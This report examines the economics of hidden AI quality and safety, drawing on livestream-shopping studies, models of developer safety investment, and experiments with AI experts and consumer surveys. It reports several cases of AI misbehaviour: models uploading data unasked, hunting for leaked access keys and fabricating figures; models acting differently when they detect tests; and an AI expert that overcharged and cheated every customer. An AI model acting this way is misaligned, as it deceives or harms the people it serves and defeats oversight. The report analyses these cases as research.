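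If buyers became less price-sensitive because they learned about quality from reviews, the change should be larger where they had less information beforehand. To test this, Cong and colleagues compare speakers with and without Zhihu's "Excellent Contributor" badge. They also compare "hard" subjects such as law and science, in which a speaker's credentials are a fair guide to quality, with "soft" ones such as travel and psychology, and buyers who already followed the speaker with those who did not.

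All three comparisons came out in the predicted direction. The table gives each shift with its standard error, which measures how far the estimate could be off by chance, in brackets. As a rule of thumb, a difference should be about twice its own standard error before one can be confident it isn't due to chance. The last column is a rough calculation that treats the two groups in each row as independent.

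| Comparison | Less known beforehand | More known beforehand | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's badge | No badge: 0.579 (0.179) | Badge: 0.402 (0.197) | 0.18 (0.27) |
| Subject | Soft: 0.683 (0.206) | Hard: 0.332 (0.183) | 0.35 (0.28) |
| Buyer | Non-follower: 0.488 (0.142) | Follower: 0.354 (0.140) | 0.13 (0.20) |

None of the differences comes close to twice its standard error. The shift for soft subjects is double the shift for hard ones, but the true difference between them could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9. Even if quality had no effect, three independent comparisons would all fall in the expected direction one time in eight.

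A fourth comparison, which divided talks into five equal groups by the speaker's number of followers, is also unclear. From the least-followed group to the most-followed, the shifts were 0.920, 0.853, 0.441, 0.375 and 0.529. The first two are the largest, as the quality explanation predicts, but they are also the least precise, with standard errors of 0.486 and 0.408.

Before the talk, followers of a speaker had an elasticity of −0.639, compared with −1.319 for everyone else. This gap of 0.68 is more than four times its standard error, but it does not show that the talk shifted the two groups' elasticities differently. It resembles the earlier finding that students gave price less weight for brands they trusted. Followers may worry less about price because they know what they are getting, but people also follow speakers because they like them, which could explain the gap too.

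Part of this gap may arise because Cong and colleagues add one to each sales figure before taking its logarithm, to keep talks with no sales in the data. If sales halve from 4 to 2, the logarithm of sales falls by 0.69, but the logarithm of sales plus one falls by only 0.51. This makes groups with few sales look less price-sensitive than they are, and followers made only about a fifth of all purchases. The same adjustment could slightly exaggerate the shift after the talk, since talks sold fewer recordings than tickets.

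The page layout is another possible cause. Before a talk, buyers saw it near the top of the page next to its competitors. Afterwards, Zhihu moved it down into a list of past talks, where finding it took a lot of scrolling. Someone who scrolls that far may not look for a cheaper alternative, and so may react less to price.

Cong and colleagues answer part of this objection. A talk's position on the page also changed gradually, rising before the event and sinking after it, while the elasticity stayed flat within each period. However, the talk moved from the upcoming talks to the past ones all at once, just as the elasticity jumped. The researchers could not measure how hard buyers had to search, and they accept that they cannot rule this explanation out.

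### A shopping assistant that answers questions

Livestreams that sell goods are closer to a trial, because the seller shows a coat or a box of fruit on camera and viewers can ask about it before they pay. The evidence that interaction helps buyers is better for livestreams, and some of it comes from a randomised experiment.

One seller in a livestream cannot answer thousands of viewers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, studied a chatbot that a large Asian shopping platform had added to its livestreams. Viewers could ask it privately about a product, the returns policy or available coupons. In a five-day experiment in February 2021, the platform gave the chatbot to half of its viewers, chosen by the last two digits of their account numbers. The researchers analysed a random sample of 132,199 viewers from both halves.

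The chatbot raised the number of orders by 3.00 percent. It also reduced the return rate on purchases from 4.0 to 3.5 percent, a relative fall of 12.55 percent.

The fall in returns is the better evidence that buyers were less uncertain. Sales can rise because a seller is charming or in a hurry, or because viewers learn about a coupon. Good information can raise sales too, but it can also reduce them by helping buyers avoid products they would regret. Suppose ten viewers like a coat that would be too small for two of them. If a persuasive seller talks all ten into buying it, two will return it. If the viewers can ask about sizes first, the seller will sell eight coats and get none back.

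Returns are also an imperfect measure. Someone who used a coupon gets less money back, so they have less reason to return the product. More importantly for hidden safety, buyers return a product only for faults they can see. They will return a coat that doesn't fit, but they will keep a baby monitor if they don't know it is sharing its recordings with strangers.

Wang and colleagues looked for more direct signs of uncertainty. The chatbot should help most with new products, which have no reviews, and returns did fall more for these. In their regressions, the effect on returns was −0.092 for new products (standard error 0.046) and −0.014 for others (standard error 0.032). As with the Zhihu comparisons, the difference between the two effects is less than twice its standard error.

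The researchers also ran an online experiment in which 150 people watched a video of a livestream and imagined they were shopping. Viewers whose video included the chatbot rated their uncertainty at 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4 for the others. They also rated the stream as more disrupted, at 4.0 compared with 2.9. The researchers estimate that the disruption slightly increased viewers' uncertainty, but that the chatbot's information reduced it by more.

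The field experiment tests whether answers to individual questions help. It does not test whether a stream needs to be live, because both halves of the audience watched the same live sellers. The same chatbot might have worked just as well with a recorded video.

### What a live demonstration can show

In *The Power of Livestream Shopping*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues followed 2,851 sellers on Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, who started livestreaming at different times between September 2019 and June 2020. They compared sellers who had started with those who had not yet started, and estimated that livestreaming raised a seller's revenue by 105.9 percent over the first six weeks.

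Little of this can be confidently attributed to better information. The same product cost 7.3 percent less in a livestream than in the seller's ordinary online shop. Sales also rose for products that never appeared in a livestream, perhaps because viewers had come to like or trust the seller.

The comparison between types of product is more useful. A livestream can show how clothes hang on a model and whether vegetables look fresh. It adds less for accessories, which don't have to fit as closely, or for packaged snacks. Zhang and colleagues measured how much a product's sales rose after it appeared in a livestream. On a logarithmic scale, where 0.69 means that sales doubled, the rise was 1.54 for clothes compared with 0.45 for accessories, and 1.01 for fresh food compared with 0.38 for snacks. The first difference is more than five times its standard error and the second is more than three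 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Sellers chose which products to show and may have picked ones that were already becoming popular, but that would explain the pattern only if they did so more for clothes and fresh food than for accessories and snacks.

Demonstrations also seem to matter most when buyers have little other information. UIC Business' *How Live Streaming Drives Online Sales* summarises a study of more than 10,000 products, in which livestreaming raised sales by over 40 percent on average. Streams that demonstrated a product helped most when it had few reviews or pictures. Streams devoted to chat and entertainment often raised sales even more, particularly for sellers who already had good ratings, so a large increase in sales doesn't show that viewers learned much about the product.

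Video can't show credence qualities, such as dolphin-friendly fishing, or the future performance of an investment fund. Chinese fund companies have sold funds by livestream since 2020. In *Social Media Livestreaming*, deHaan, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied 27,046 of these streams, which typically lasted an hour and drew 47,000 views. Fund representatives talked about markets and answered questions, and viewers could buy by tapping an icon on the screen.

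The streams helped sell funds. Many Chinese funds come in two classes that hold the same investments but charge fees differently, and sometimes a stream offered only one of them. After the stream began, that class was 55 percent more likely than the other to join the app's list of the day's most popular funds. Since both classes had the same managers and past returns, the stream is the most likely reason for the difference.

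To find out whether viewers had learned anything, deHaan and colleagues looked at how their investments performed. Funds tended to livestream after a run of good results, and their performance then dropped sharply. People who bought in response to a stream would have done better with an index fund or even cash. Funds attracted more money when their speakers were physically attractive and sounded excited. They also attracted 47 percent more when the fund's own manager took part, but those funds still performed badly afterwards.

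Viewers might have chosen even worse investments without the streams, and a run of unusually good returns tends to end with or without a livestream. Viewers also had little new to learn from the streams, because Chinese regulators forbid speakers to predict a fund's performance and largely limit what they can say about the fund to what is already in its prospectus.

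## Does the lemons result carry over to AI safety?

Only part of the lemons result carries over to AI safety. Buyers who cannot judge safety have good reason to discount every AI system. But an AI developer may not know how safe its system is, whereas the car owners in Akerlof's model know how good their cars are. An extra copy of a safe system may also cost no more to supply than one of an unsafe system. Hidden safety is therefore more likely to discourage developers from spending on safety than to drive safe systems off the market.

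### What developers know

Developers know some things long before their customers do. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of misbehaviour by its models, the earliest from October 2025. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models had uploaded data to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. One model had searched the internet for other people's leaked access keys, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.

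OpenAI could have known about any of this for at most eleven months. The company told Fried and Sabin that it had lacked the controls to catch such behaviour and that its models had improved faster than it expected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, gives more general reasons why developers can be wrong about their own systems. Tests differ from real use, and models increasingly detect tests and behave differently during them, so finding no serious fault does not show that the risk is low.

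If developers know no more than their customers, as in Akerlof's case of equal ignorance, safe sellers have no more reason to leave the market than unsafe ones. In the example of systems worth 100 and 40, customers would still pay 70 for either kind, and every developer would sell if each copy cost them 60. If each copy cost them 80, they would all leave, which would be the right outcome given what anyone knows, because a system picked at random is worth only 70.

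Real developers are somewhere in between. A developer usually can't prove that its system is safe, but it may have records of incidents suggesting that the system is unsafe. This resembles Durvasula and Roughgarden's example of a seller who may have received a warning. Customers who suspect such records exist have reason to offer less to every developer, including those that have none.

Developers also partly choose how much they know about their systems' faults. A developer that looks for faults and finds them has to fix them, disclose them or hide them. One that doesn't look can honestly tell customers that it knows of no problems. If developers know no more than buyers, adverse selection doesn't arise, but the systems are no safer.

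### A cost per copy or a cost per system

Some safety measures, such as having a person or a second model check each answer, cost money every time somebody uses the system. Others, such as collecting training data that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, have mostly one-off costs. The lemons result requires the first kind of cost, because a seller withdraws only if the price is below the extra cost of selling another copy.

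Suppose a developer has 100 customers and pays 20 per customer to run its system, whether or not the system is safe. Making it safe costs a one-time 3,000. If customers could see the difference, each would pay 60 more for the safe system. That would bring in an extra 6,000, twice the cost of making it safe.

If customers can't see the difference, they pay the same either way and the developer loses the whole 3,000. It still won't leave the market, because once it has spent the money, it earns 50 per customer at a price of 70 and would earn 20 even at a price of 40. But it has no reason to spend another 3,000 on its next system. If customers realise that every developer is in this position, they will expect unsafe systems and pay only 40.

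Customers end up with unsafe systems at a low price, as they would in a market for lemons, but no safe seller has been driven out. Economists call this problem hidden effort, or moral hazard, as opposed to hidden type. A developer decides how much to spend on safety, whereas the owner of a used car is stuck with the car they have. Testing for adverse selection by counting the safe developers that leave the market would not detect hidden effort.

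Hidden effort is also harder to fix with a higher price. A developer that already has a safe system will keep selling it as long as the price is above the cost of each copy. But a developer will only build a safe system if customers pay more for it than for an unsafe one.

Not every customer has to do so. If well-informed customers negotiate their own contracts and pay 60 more for a safe system, 50 of them will cover the 3,000. That is half the customers if the developer has 100, but only one in a thousand if it has 50,000. A small minority of careful buyers could therefore make safety worthwhile for a large developer, as long as it sells everyone the same system instead of reserving the safe version for customers who check.

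However, AI providers may spend too little on safety even when buyers are well informed. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. Everyone in this market knows how often accidents happen. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider benefits from safety only because it can charge more for a safer language model. It bargains with each firm over the fee, so it gets only part of what its safety spending is worth.

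The shortfall can be large. Suppose the firms pay a flat subscription, the provider gets half the gains from each bargain, and the provider needs four times as much safety data to double the benefit to a firm. If the firms also collect safety data themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider will collect only a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms make up the difference, so their products are just as safe, but making them safe costs more. If the firms collect none, the products are less safe because the provider spends too little.

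Competition between the firms has the opposite effect. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Tsoy's results apply to fairly common errors that become rarer with more training data, and do not cover catastrophic harm.

### When only some users understand the evidence

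*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) studies how many users must understand evidence of quality before a firm will pay to improve quality. In the model, two firms each choose between an ordinary AI system and a more reliable one, which makes fewer errors but is slower, costs more to run and has a one-off development cost.

A firm that builds the reliable system can also pay for truthful certification, and the more it spends, the greater the number of users who understand that the system is better. The other users compare only price and speed. The firms then set their prices. Each firm has some users who prefer it for other reasons, such as a familiar interface, so it can charge slightly more without losing every customer.

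If its rival stays ordinary, the reliable firm's profit per user in the market is:

(3t + λv − ℓ − c)² / 18t − certification cost − development cost

Let v be the value of reliability to a user, λ the share of users who understand the certification, ℓ each user's loss from the slower speed, c the extra running cost per user, and t the strength of users' other preferences. Two ordinary firms each earn t/2. The reliable firm can earn more than that only if λv is greater than ℓ + c. Before one-off costs, reliability benefits society whenever v is greater than ℓ + c, because users who don't understand the certification also benefit from fewer errors.

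Suppose reliability is worth 60 to users, the slower speed makes the system worth 5 less to them, the extra running cost is 10 and t is 30. If a quarter of users understand, λv and ℓ + c are both 15, so the firm gains nothing from reliability. Suppose it can raise this share by ten percentage points at a cost of 1 per user in the market, with further increases costing progressively more. The firm does best by raising the share to 36 percent, which increases its profit before development costs from 15 to only 16.1, so it will spend at most 1.1 on development. Yet for society, making one firm reliable would be worth a development cost of up to 23.

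The table applies the same formulas to other starting points. Development costs are per user in the market.

| Users who understand before the firm pays for certification | Users who understand afterwards | Both firms stay ordinary if development costs more than | One reliable firm benefits society if development costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 0 | 19 |
| A quarter | 36% | 2 | 23 |
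| Half | 63% | 7 | 26 |
| Three quarters | 89% | 14 | 29 |

Zhang and colleagues call the range between the last two figures in each row a quality trap, in which both firms sell the ordinary system although society would be better off if one didn't. At lower development costs, the model has several possible outcomes. If three quarters of users understand at the start, both firms choose the reliable system at costs below about 10, and only one does between 10 and 14. If a quarter understand, the firms could settle on either two reliable systems or two ordinary ones at costs from 1.1 to 2.1, and neither would then want to switch alone.

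Zhang and colleagues point out that this differs from the lemons problem because the firms choose their quality. The trap also depends on the strong assumption that users who don't understand certification give reliability no weight, even when one firm has a certificate and charges more. In Wolinsky's model, buyers learn about quality from the price. If users here did the same, the trap would be smaller.

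Liability for errors can shrink the trap without users understanding anything. If errors cost a firm with an ordinary system an extra 10 per user, the reliable system no longer has a cost disadvantage. In the row where a quarter of users understand, both firms then stay ordinary only if development costs more than about 5, rather than about 2.

### Customers who can leave

Someone who sells a used car may never meet the buyer again, but an AI company wants its customers to renew their subscriptions. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models companies that buy answers from a language model, check them and resell them. Users can see the price and which language model a company uses, but not how carefully it checks the answers. In the paper's model, users who get a wrong answer notice and leave for good.

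A company will check its answers only if

cost of checking ≤ δ × reduction in the chance of an error × value of keeping the customer

where δ is the value today of one unit of income in the next period. If the company cares nothing about future income, δ is zero and it does no checking. Otherwise, the price has to include a profit, because a customer who brings in no profit isn't worth keeping.

In their numerical example, δ is 0.95. The cheaper of two models costs 0.05 per answer, and 20 percent of its answers are wrong. Spending 0.125 per answer on checking cuts the error rate to about 10 percent. The lowest price at which a company would do this much checking is 0.36, about half of which is profit. At that error rate, an answer is worth 0.75 on average to users with little at stake and 1.71 to those with a lot at stake, so both groups gain from paying 0.36.

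Iyidogan and Ozkes find that companies check more carefully when more of their users have a lot at stake, as in law or medicine. Once such users make up about a quarter of the market, it is better to switch to a more expensive model that makes fewer errors.

These results depend on users noticing every error. If they noticed only one in ten, then by the same reasoning the price would have to be 0.95 to keep the amount of checking the same. Users with little at stake would no longer buy.

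Rare errors are an even bigger problem. If only 0.2 percent of answers were wrong before checking, and the same checking still halved that rate, the price would have to be 6.8, more than twice what a correct answer is worth to anyone in the example. A company has little to fear from cutting corners when the consequences will probably never appear. The prospect of losing a customer can keep companies careful about frequent, obvious mistakes, but it protects much less against the rare, serious harm that matters most for safety.

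It helps with this that a few large, well-known companies are the main sellers. In Iyidogan and Ozkes' model, a company that makes an error loses one user, and new users arrive knowing nothing about past errors. A famous AI company can lose thousands of customers when a failure makes the news. If it has millions of customers, a fault that any one of them is unlikely to encounter may still turn up every week. But other customers have to hear about the failure, and somebody has to trace the harm to the right system, which is difficult if, for example, a leaked file could have come from several places.

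Customers may also blame the whole industry for one company's failure. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing to sell shares about serious incidents involving any frontier AI (the most advanced systems), even when its own models are not the cause. When companies share a reputation, one company's caution also benefits its rivals. If customers pay for the average safety of three equally large sellers, one that makes its system safe raises everyone's price by 20, which is less than the extra 40 per copy that safety cost in the earlier example. With a thousand sellers, the increase would be only 0.06.

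Even one-off trades can work if sellers charge prices that give them a reason to be honest, but AI agents may not be good at setting such prices. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played both experts and customers. The experts often set prices at which customers could expect to lose money, and the one-off markets without liability broke down.

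### Systems that change after the sale

The seller of a used car can't change it after the sale, but developers run many AI systems on their own computers and can change them at any time. A customer who tests a system carefully in March may therefore learn little about the system they are using in June. Such changes can help customers, because a developer can fix a dangerous fault for everyone at once. They also give the developer another way to save money without customers noticing.

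Iyidogan and Ozkes assume that a company keeps the same model and price throughout, which rules out secretly switching to a cheaper model. In their example, the better model costs 0.30 per answer and is wrong 13 percent of the time, while the cheaper one costs 0.05 and is wrong 20 percent of the time. A company that could secretly switch would save 0.25 per answer, and its customers might take a while to notice the extra errors. It would keep the better model only if it valued their future business enough to give up that saving.

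A system can also become less safe without changing, for example when attackers find new ways to manipulate it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which argues for testing AI systems throughout their use, cites a report that attackers fed malicious prompts to AI tools at more than ninety organisations in 2025. It also cites a finding that fewer than half of organisations, and 9 percent of small firms, monitor their AI systems for accuracy, misuse and changes in performance. Many business customers are therefore unlikely to notice a decline in safety or punish the developer for it.

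Those businesses often sell the results to their own customers, who can't see how carefully anyone checked them. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* describes research by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu on what happens when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Competition gives firms a reason to use the work unchecked, and the risks build up unnoticed. Checking the work with another AI system may not help if both systems make the same mistakes.

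### Harm to people who are not buyers

Even perfectly informed customers would discount too little for harm to other people. Suppose an unsafe system is worth 40 to its user but does 60 of damage to strangers, perhaps by helping to spread convincing scams. The user will still pay up to 40. If the system costs 20 to supply, the developer makes a profit of up to 20 on a sale that leaves society 40 worse off. More information about safety wouldn't stop the sale unless the user cared about the strangers.

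Investors have better access to information about risks to themselves. In Anthropic's filing, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks to shareholders, according to Ortutay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus to cover them.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model a single developer that can release a system to everybody or try it on a small group first. Nobody knows for certain how harmful the system is. Buyers subtract the harm they expect to suffer from their own use, so if the system would otherwise be worth 100 and they expect 30 of harm, they pay 70. This discount doesn't require the developer to know more than buyers do, so it isn't a lemons effect. In another version of the model,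 buyers overlook the harm to themselves and pay the full 100, so hidden danger produces no discount.

Buyers also ignore the harm their use does to others. Suppose there are 1,000 people, including the developer, and each sale is expected to do 0.1 of harm to each of them, or 100 in total. The developer receives 70 from each sale and suffers only 0.1 of the harm, so it releases the system to everyone without a trial, even though society loses 30 on average from each sale.

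A trial could be very valuable. Suppose it would show whether the total harm per sale is 0 or 200, and both are equally likely. Society could then release the system if it was harmless, gaining 70 per sale, and withdraw it otherwise. The average gain would be 35 per sale, minus any harm during the trial, compared with an average loss of 30 without the trial.

When the developer in this model runs a trial, it tends to include too many people because it ignores most of the harm from exposing each additional person. It chooses the group's size by weighing the benefit of learning more against the share of that harm it does count. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the group's size, a developer that puts the ratio of benefit to harm twice as high as society does will choose a group four times as large as society would.

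Making the developer pay for harm to others solves the problem only if the developer agrees with society about the risks and can afford to pay. An optimistic developer that expects 20 of harm per sale, when society expects 100, will still release the system at a price of 70. Limited liability leads to the same problem even when they agree about the risks. If the developer can never owe more than its revenue, it will pay either 0 or 70 per sale, 35 on average, so it again releases the system without a trial.

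Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that a regulator should limit the size of the trial, then approve or ban the system based on the results. In their model, this achieves the best possible outcome, partly because everyone sees the results. But a developer that could hide a bad result from customers might hide it from the regulator too.

The conclusion also depends on what the developer can choose. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer decide how novel to make its system, and assumed that more novel systems had more uncertain risks. They found that neither required testing nor regulatory approval was enough, because the developer would still build systems that were too risky. Required testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap. In the 2025 version, the developer has already designed its system, so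 the regulator only has to decide who may use it.

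## Do people choosing AI systems discount for hidden quality?

In experiments, people use AI systems less when more of the available systems are bad and they can't tell which. But they adjust too little, and they still make many decisions themselves even when they can recognise a good system. None of the studies cited here measures a discount for hidden safety in actual prices. The evidence comes from experiments on other kinds of quality, surveys about hypothetical products, and market prices that depend on many things besides safety.

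### Three, six or nine bad systems in ten

Erlei and colleagues built a small version of Akerlof's market, in which 330 paid participants each made 30 decisions. Ten were about whether a photograph of skin showed cancer, ten about whether a bank should approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Each correct decision earned 30 coins, worth ten pence.

Participants could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group. Participants weren't told how many, but they learned after each decision whether the answer was right. The researchers replaced the pool every time, so anyone who found a good system couldn't keep using it.

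Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw a test accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. A last group of 30 people, whose pool had nine bad systems, saw the quality of each system's training data as well, so they could identify the good system with certainty.

The researchers expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. The table compares this with the AI systems' accuracy. Its last column combines the people who saw only names with those who saw accuracy scores, because the two groups handed over decisions at similar rates.

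| Bad systems in the pool | Right answers from a random system | Right answers from a random system with a high score | Decisions people handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 of 10 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

People who saw only names would have earned most by handing every decision to AI when three systems were bad and keeping every decision themselves when six or nine were. Instead, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. They made a matching error when asked how many systems were bad, guessing too high when the answer was three and too low when it was six or nine, and their guesses barely improved with practice.

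Accuracy scores did not change how often people used AI, but they helped people choose better systems. Out of a possible 300 coins per task, people who saw the scores earned 36 more than people who didn't when three systems were bad, and 24 more when six were. When nine were bad, they earned 8 more, a difference that could be due to chance.

The people who could identify the good system handed it only 58 percent of their decisions. This cost them an average of 147 of the 810 coins they could have expected from always using it. Dislike of risk is unlikely to explain this, because a system that was right nine times in ten was also the less risky choice. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI in general.

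### From use to willingness to pay

Instead of paying for an AI system, participants in this experiment gave up what they could earn by answering themselves, which the researchers put at 16.5 coins, or 55 percent of 30. This price did not vary, except that people who were better at a task gave up more. The experiment therefore measures how often people use AI at roughly one price, not how much they would be willing to pay for it.

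A decision by a good system earns 27 coins on average, and one by a bad system earns 4.5. Someone who cares only about the average should pay 27 coins for a system known to be good. For a system chosen at random, they should deduct the 22.5-coin difference multiplied by the share of bad systems. The right discount is therefore 6.75 coins when three of the ten systems are bad, 13.5 when six are bad and 20.25 when nine are bad.

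The discount could be almost any size. Suppose a participant would hand a decision to a system known to be good, but not to a random one. Their willingness to pay is above 16.5 for the good system and below 16.5 for the random one, so it could have fallen from 17 to 16 or from 27 to 7. To measure the discount, the researchers would have had to let people bid for the right to hand over a decision, once with a system known to be good and once with a random one.

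Still, the results give some idea of how much hidden quality reduces use. With nine bad systems, people handed over 58 percent of decisions when they could be sure which system was good and 33 percent when they couldn't, a difference of about 25 percentage points. They kept the remaining 42 percent of decisions even when nothing was hidden, so that part isn't a discount for hidden quality. A researcher who compared people's use of AI with ideal use would wrongly include it in the discount.

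When only three systems were bad, people showed little sign of discounting for hidden quality. Those who saw only names used AI about as often as those who could identify a good system with certainty, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of ten points.

The experiment doesn't test adverse selection, because its sellers were simulated and could not leave. Erlei and colleagues point out that it doesn't test safety either. Its hidden qualities were accuracy and training data quality, and participants saw the result of every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people might underestimate safety risks even under full disclosure. Participants misjudged how common the bad systems were even though those systems failed 85 percent of the time. They would have much less evidence if a bad system failed once in ten thousand uses.

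### Human experts and AI experts

Safety also depends on what sellers do when buyers can't see it. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* reports experiments in which experts could cheat customers for money.

Each customer had a problem that was equally likely to be big or small, but only an expert could tell which. Solving it was worth 10 to the customer. A big treatment solved either kind of problem and cost the expert 6, while a small treatment solved only small problems and cost 2. Four experts each posted prices for the two treatments. Customers could choose an expert and accept whatever treatment and bill the expert gave them, or stay out of the market and receive 1.6. With no rules, a selfish expert would always give the small treatment and charge for the big one.

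When the experts were people, 66 percent of about 300 customers chose one. For about 600 other customers, the expert was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model instructed to earn as much as possible for the person it represented. Between 44 and 50 percent of these customers chose an expert, depending on what data about earlier markets the model had received.

These customers were right to be wary, because the model cheated every one of them. Its lowest price for the big treatment was 5. Half of the problems stayed unsolved, so a customer could expect to gain nothing at that price. At its highest price, 7, customers lost 2 on average. By contrast, about 30 percent of the human experts planned to cheat at least one customer. The table shows the average total earnings of four customers and four experts.

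| Market without rules | Customers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| AI experts charging 5 | 3.6 | 5.2 |
| AI experts charging 7 | −0.8 to −0.3 | 9.3 to 10.0 |
| Nobody buys | 6.4 | 0 |

Customers would have done better to avoid experts who used AI, but experts earned more by using AI than by doing the work themselves. Sellers would therefore have a reason to switch to AI even though it made the market as a whole worse off.

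Prices also differed, so the gap between 66 percent and 44 to 50 percent does not measure distrust in AI alone. At 5, the model was cheaper than most human experts. But the big treatment cost 6 to provide, so an attentive customer could work out that an expert charging 5 would never provide it. Customers came no more often at a price of 5 than at 7, so a lower price did nothing to make up for the risk of bad treatment.

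Under a different rule, which let experts charge only for the treatment they gave, a higher price seems to have attracted customers. One version of the model charged 4 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one, making a profit of 2 on the first and 1 on the second, and about half of the customers came. Another version charged 4 and 8. It made 2 on either treatment, so cheating would not have raised its profit, and 67 percent of customers came, about the same share as for human experts. Price may not be the only reason, because customers knew that the second version had seen data from human markets. But this version still gave everyone the small treatment. Customers had mistakenly taken its prices as a sign of honesty, though that might have been sensible with a human expert.

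When the law required experts to solve the customer's problem, 77 to 78 percent of customers bought, whether the expert was a person or an AI. This suggests that the earlier gap came from fear of bad treatment rather than a general dislike of AI.

Erlei also simulated markets in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both the customers and the experts. Without liability, no customer in any of these markets bought anything, a total collapse of the kind in Akerlof's model. Some experts had instructions to be fair or to maximise everyone's earnings, and many of them would have been honest, but customers couldn't see those instructions and didn't buy from them either. With liability, every customer bought. Newer models might behave differently.

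### When customers can see the instructions

The last of these experiments comes closest to testing the lemons problem. Human experts could let the model set their prices and choose their treatments. In some markets the model always had selfish instructions. In others the experts chose its instructions. They could tell it to maximise their own earnings, maximise everyone's earnings or treat both sides equally, or they could give it no goal. Only some customers could see the instructions. The table shows the share of customers who bought when there were no rules against cheating.

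| | Instructions hidden | Instructions visible |
|---|---|---|
| The model always has selfish instructions | 70% | 56% |
| Experts choose the instructions | 66% | 80% |

Letting customers see the models' instructions made them less likely to buy when every model was selfish, and more likely to buy when some were not. It also changed which experts they chose. When experts could choose their model's instructions, 53 percent of the customers who bought went to an expert with a selfish model if the instructions were hidden, compared with 11 percent if they were visible. The share who went to an expert whose model maximised everyone's earnings was 20 percent with hidden instructions and 58 percent with visible ones.

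The selfish model charged 5 for the big treatment and the more generous one charged 8. Customers who couldn't tell them apart mostly took the cheaper offer, but those who could were willing to pay 3 more in real money. This was a good decision, because an honest expert charging 4 and 8 leaves a customer with an average gain of 4, while a selfish one charging 5 leaves no gain. The market achieved 74 percent of its possible earnings when instructions were visible and 52 percent when they were hidden.

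The experts didn't know that customers might see the instructions, so they could not have set their prices with this in mind. The difference therefore comes from customers' reactions. It shows that better sellers can lose most of their customers when quality is hidden, but not how large a price cut would have brought those customers back.

Customers in the experiment could assume that the instructions they saw were real, and the model mostly followed them. Real buyers would have a harder time because they would also have to trust that the developer had disclosed the system's instructions truthfully and that the system would follow them in untested situations.

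### What people say they would pay for privacy

Surveys can cover qualities that are harder to test in a laboratory. In June 2026, Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each respondent was shown six pairs of hypothetical plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans differed in monthly price, whether employees reviewed conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

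Zou, who works for the company Profound, estimated how each feature changed the chance that people picked a plan. Removing human review raised this chance by 11.6 percentage points, and an extra dollar a month lowered it by about 1 point. Avoiding human review was therefore worth $11.20 a month. The table also shows that two of the values rose when people imagined using the assistant for a sensitive task.

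| Promise | Average value per month | Tasks that are not sensitive | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | little change | little change |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

Users may notice sponsored answers, but they cannot check who reads their conversations or what a company later does with them. Human review and training on conversations are therefore credence qualities. Because this report counts privacy as part of safety, survey responses about these two practices are the closest survey evidence on hidden safety.

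The $11.20 measures the difference in value between a plan that really has no human review and one that does, because the survey described each plan's features as facts. It corresponds to the difference of 60 between a safe and an unsafe system in the earlier example. The discount is this difference multiplied by how likely people think it is that a company will break its promise. If a user puts that probability at one in four, the discount is a quarter of $11.20, or $2.80, and the user would pay $8.40 extra for the promise. Zou did not vary whether people could check the promises, so the survey can't be used to estimate that probability.

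The amounts may also be too high. People were not spending their own money, and Zou left out cases where they chose neither plan. More than 80 percent of users said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Some of those who hadn't paid may have doubted that companies would keep their privacy promises. Others may not have looked into it, since about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Many companies publish this, so some of what buyers don't know isn't hidden.

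### Do people pay more for systems they trust?

Zou also asked people to rank AI assistants by how much they trusted them. Among people who used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, 76 percent put it in their top three, compared with 41 percent of those who knew of it but didn't use it. This 35-point gap was the largest for any assistant. The gap for ChatGPT was 24 points.

Zou says that companies earn this trust through use. If so, trying a system would reduce buyers' doubts. But people may have chosen Claude because they already trusted it, and Zou acknowledges that a single survey can't separate the two explanations.

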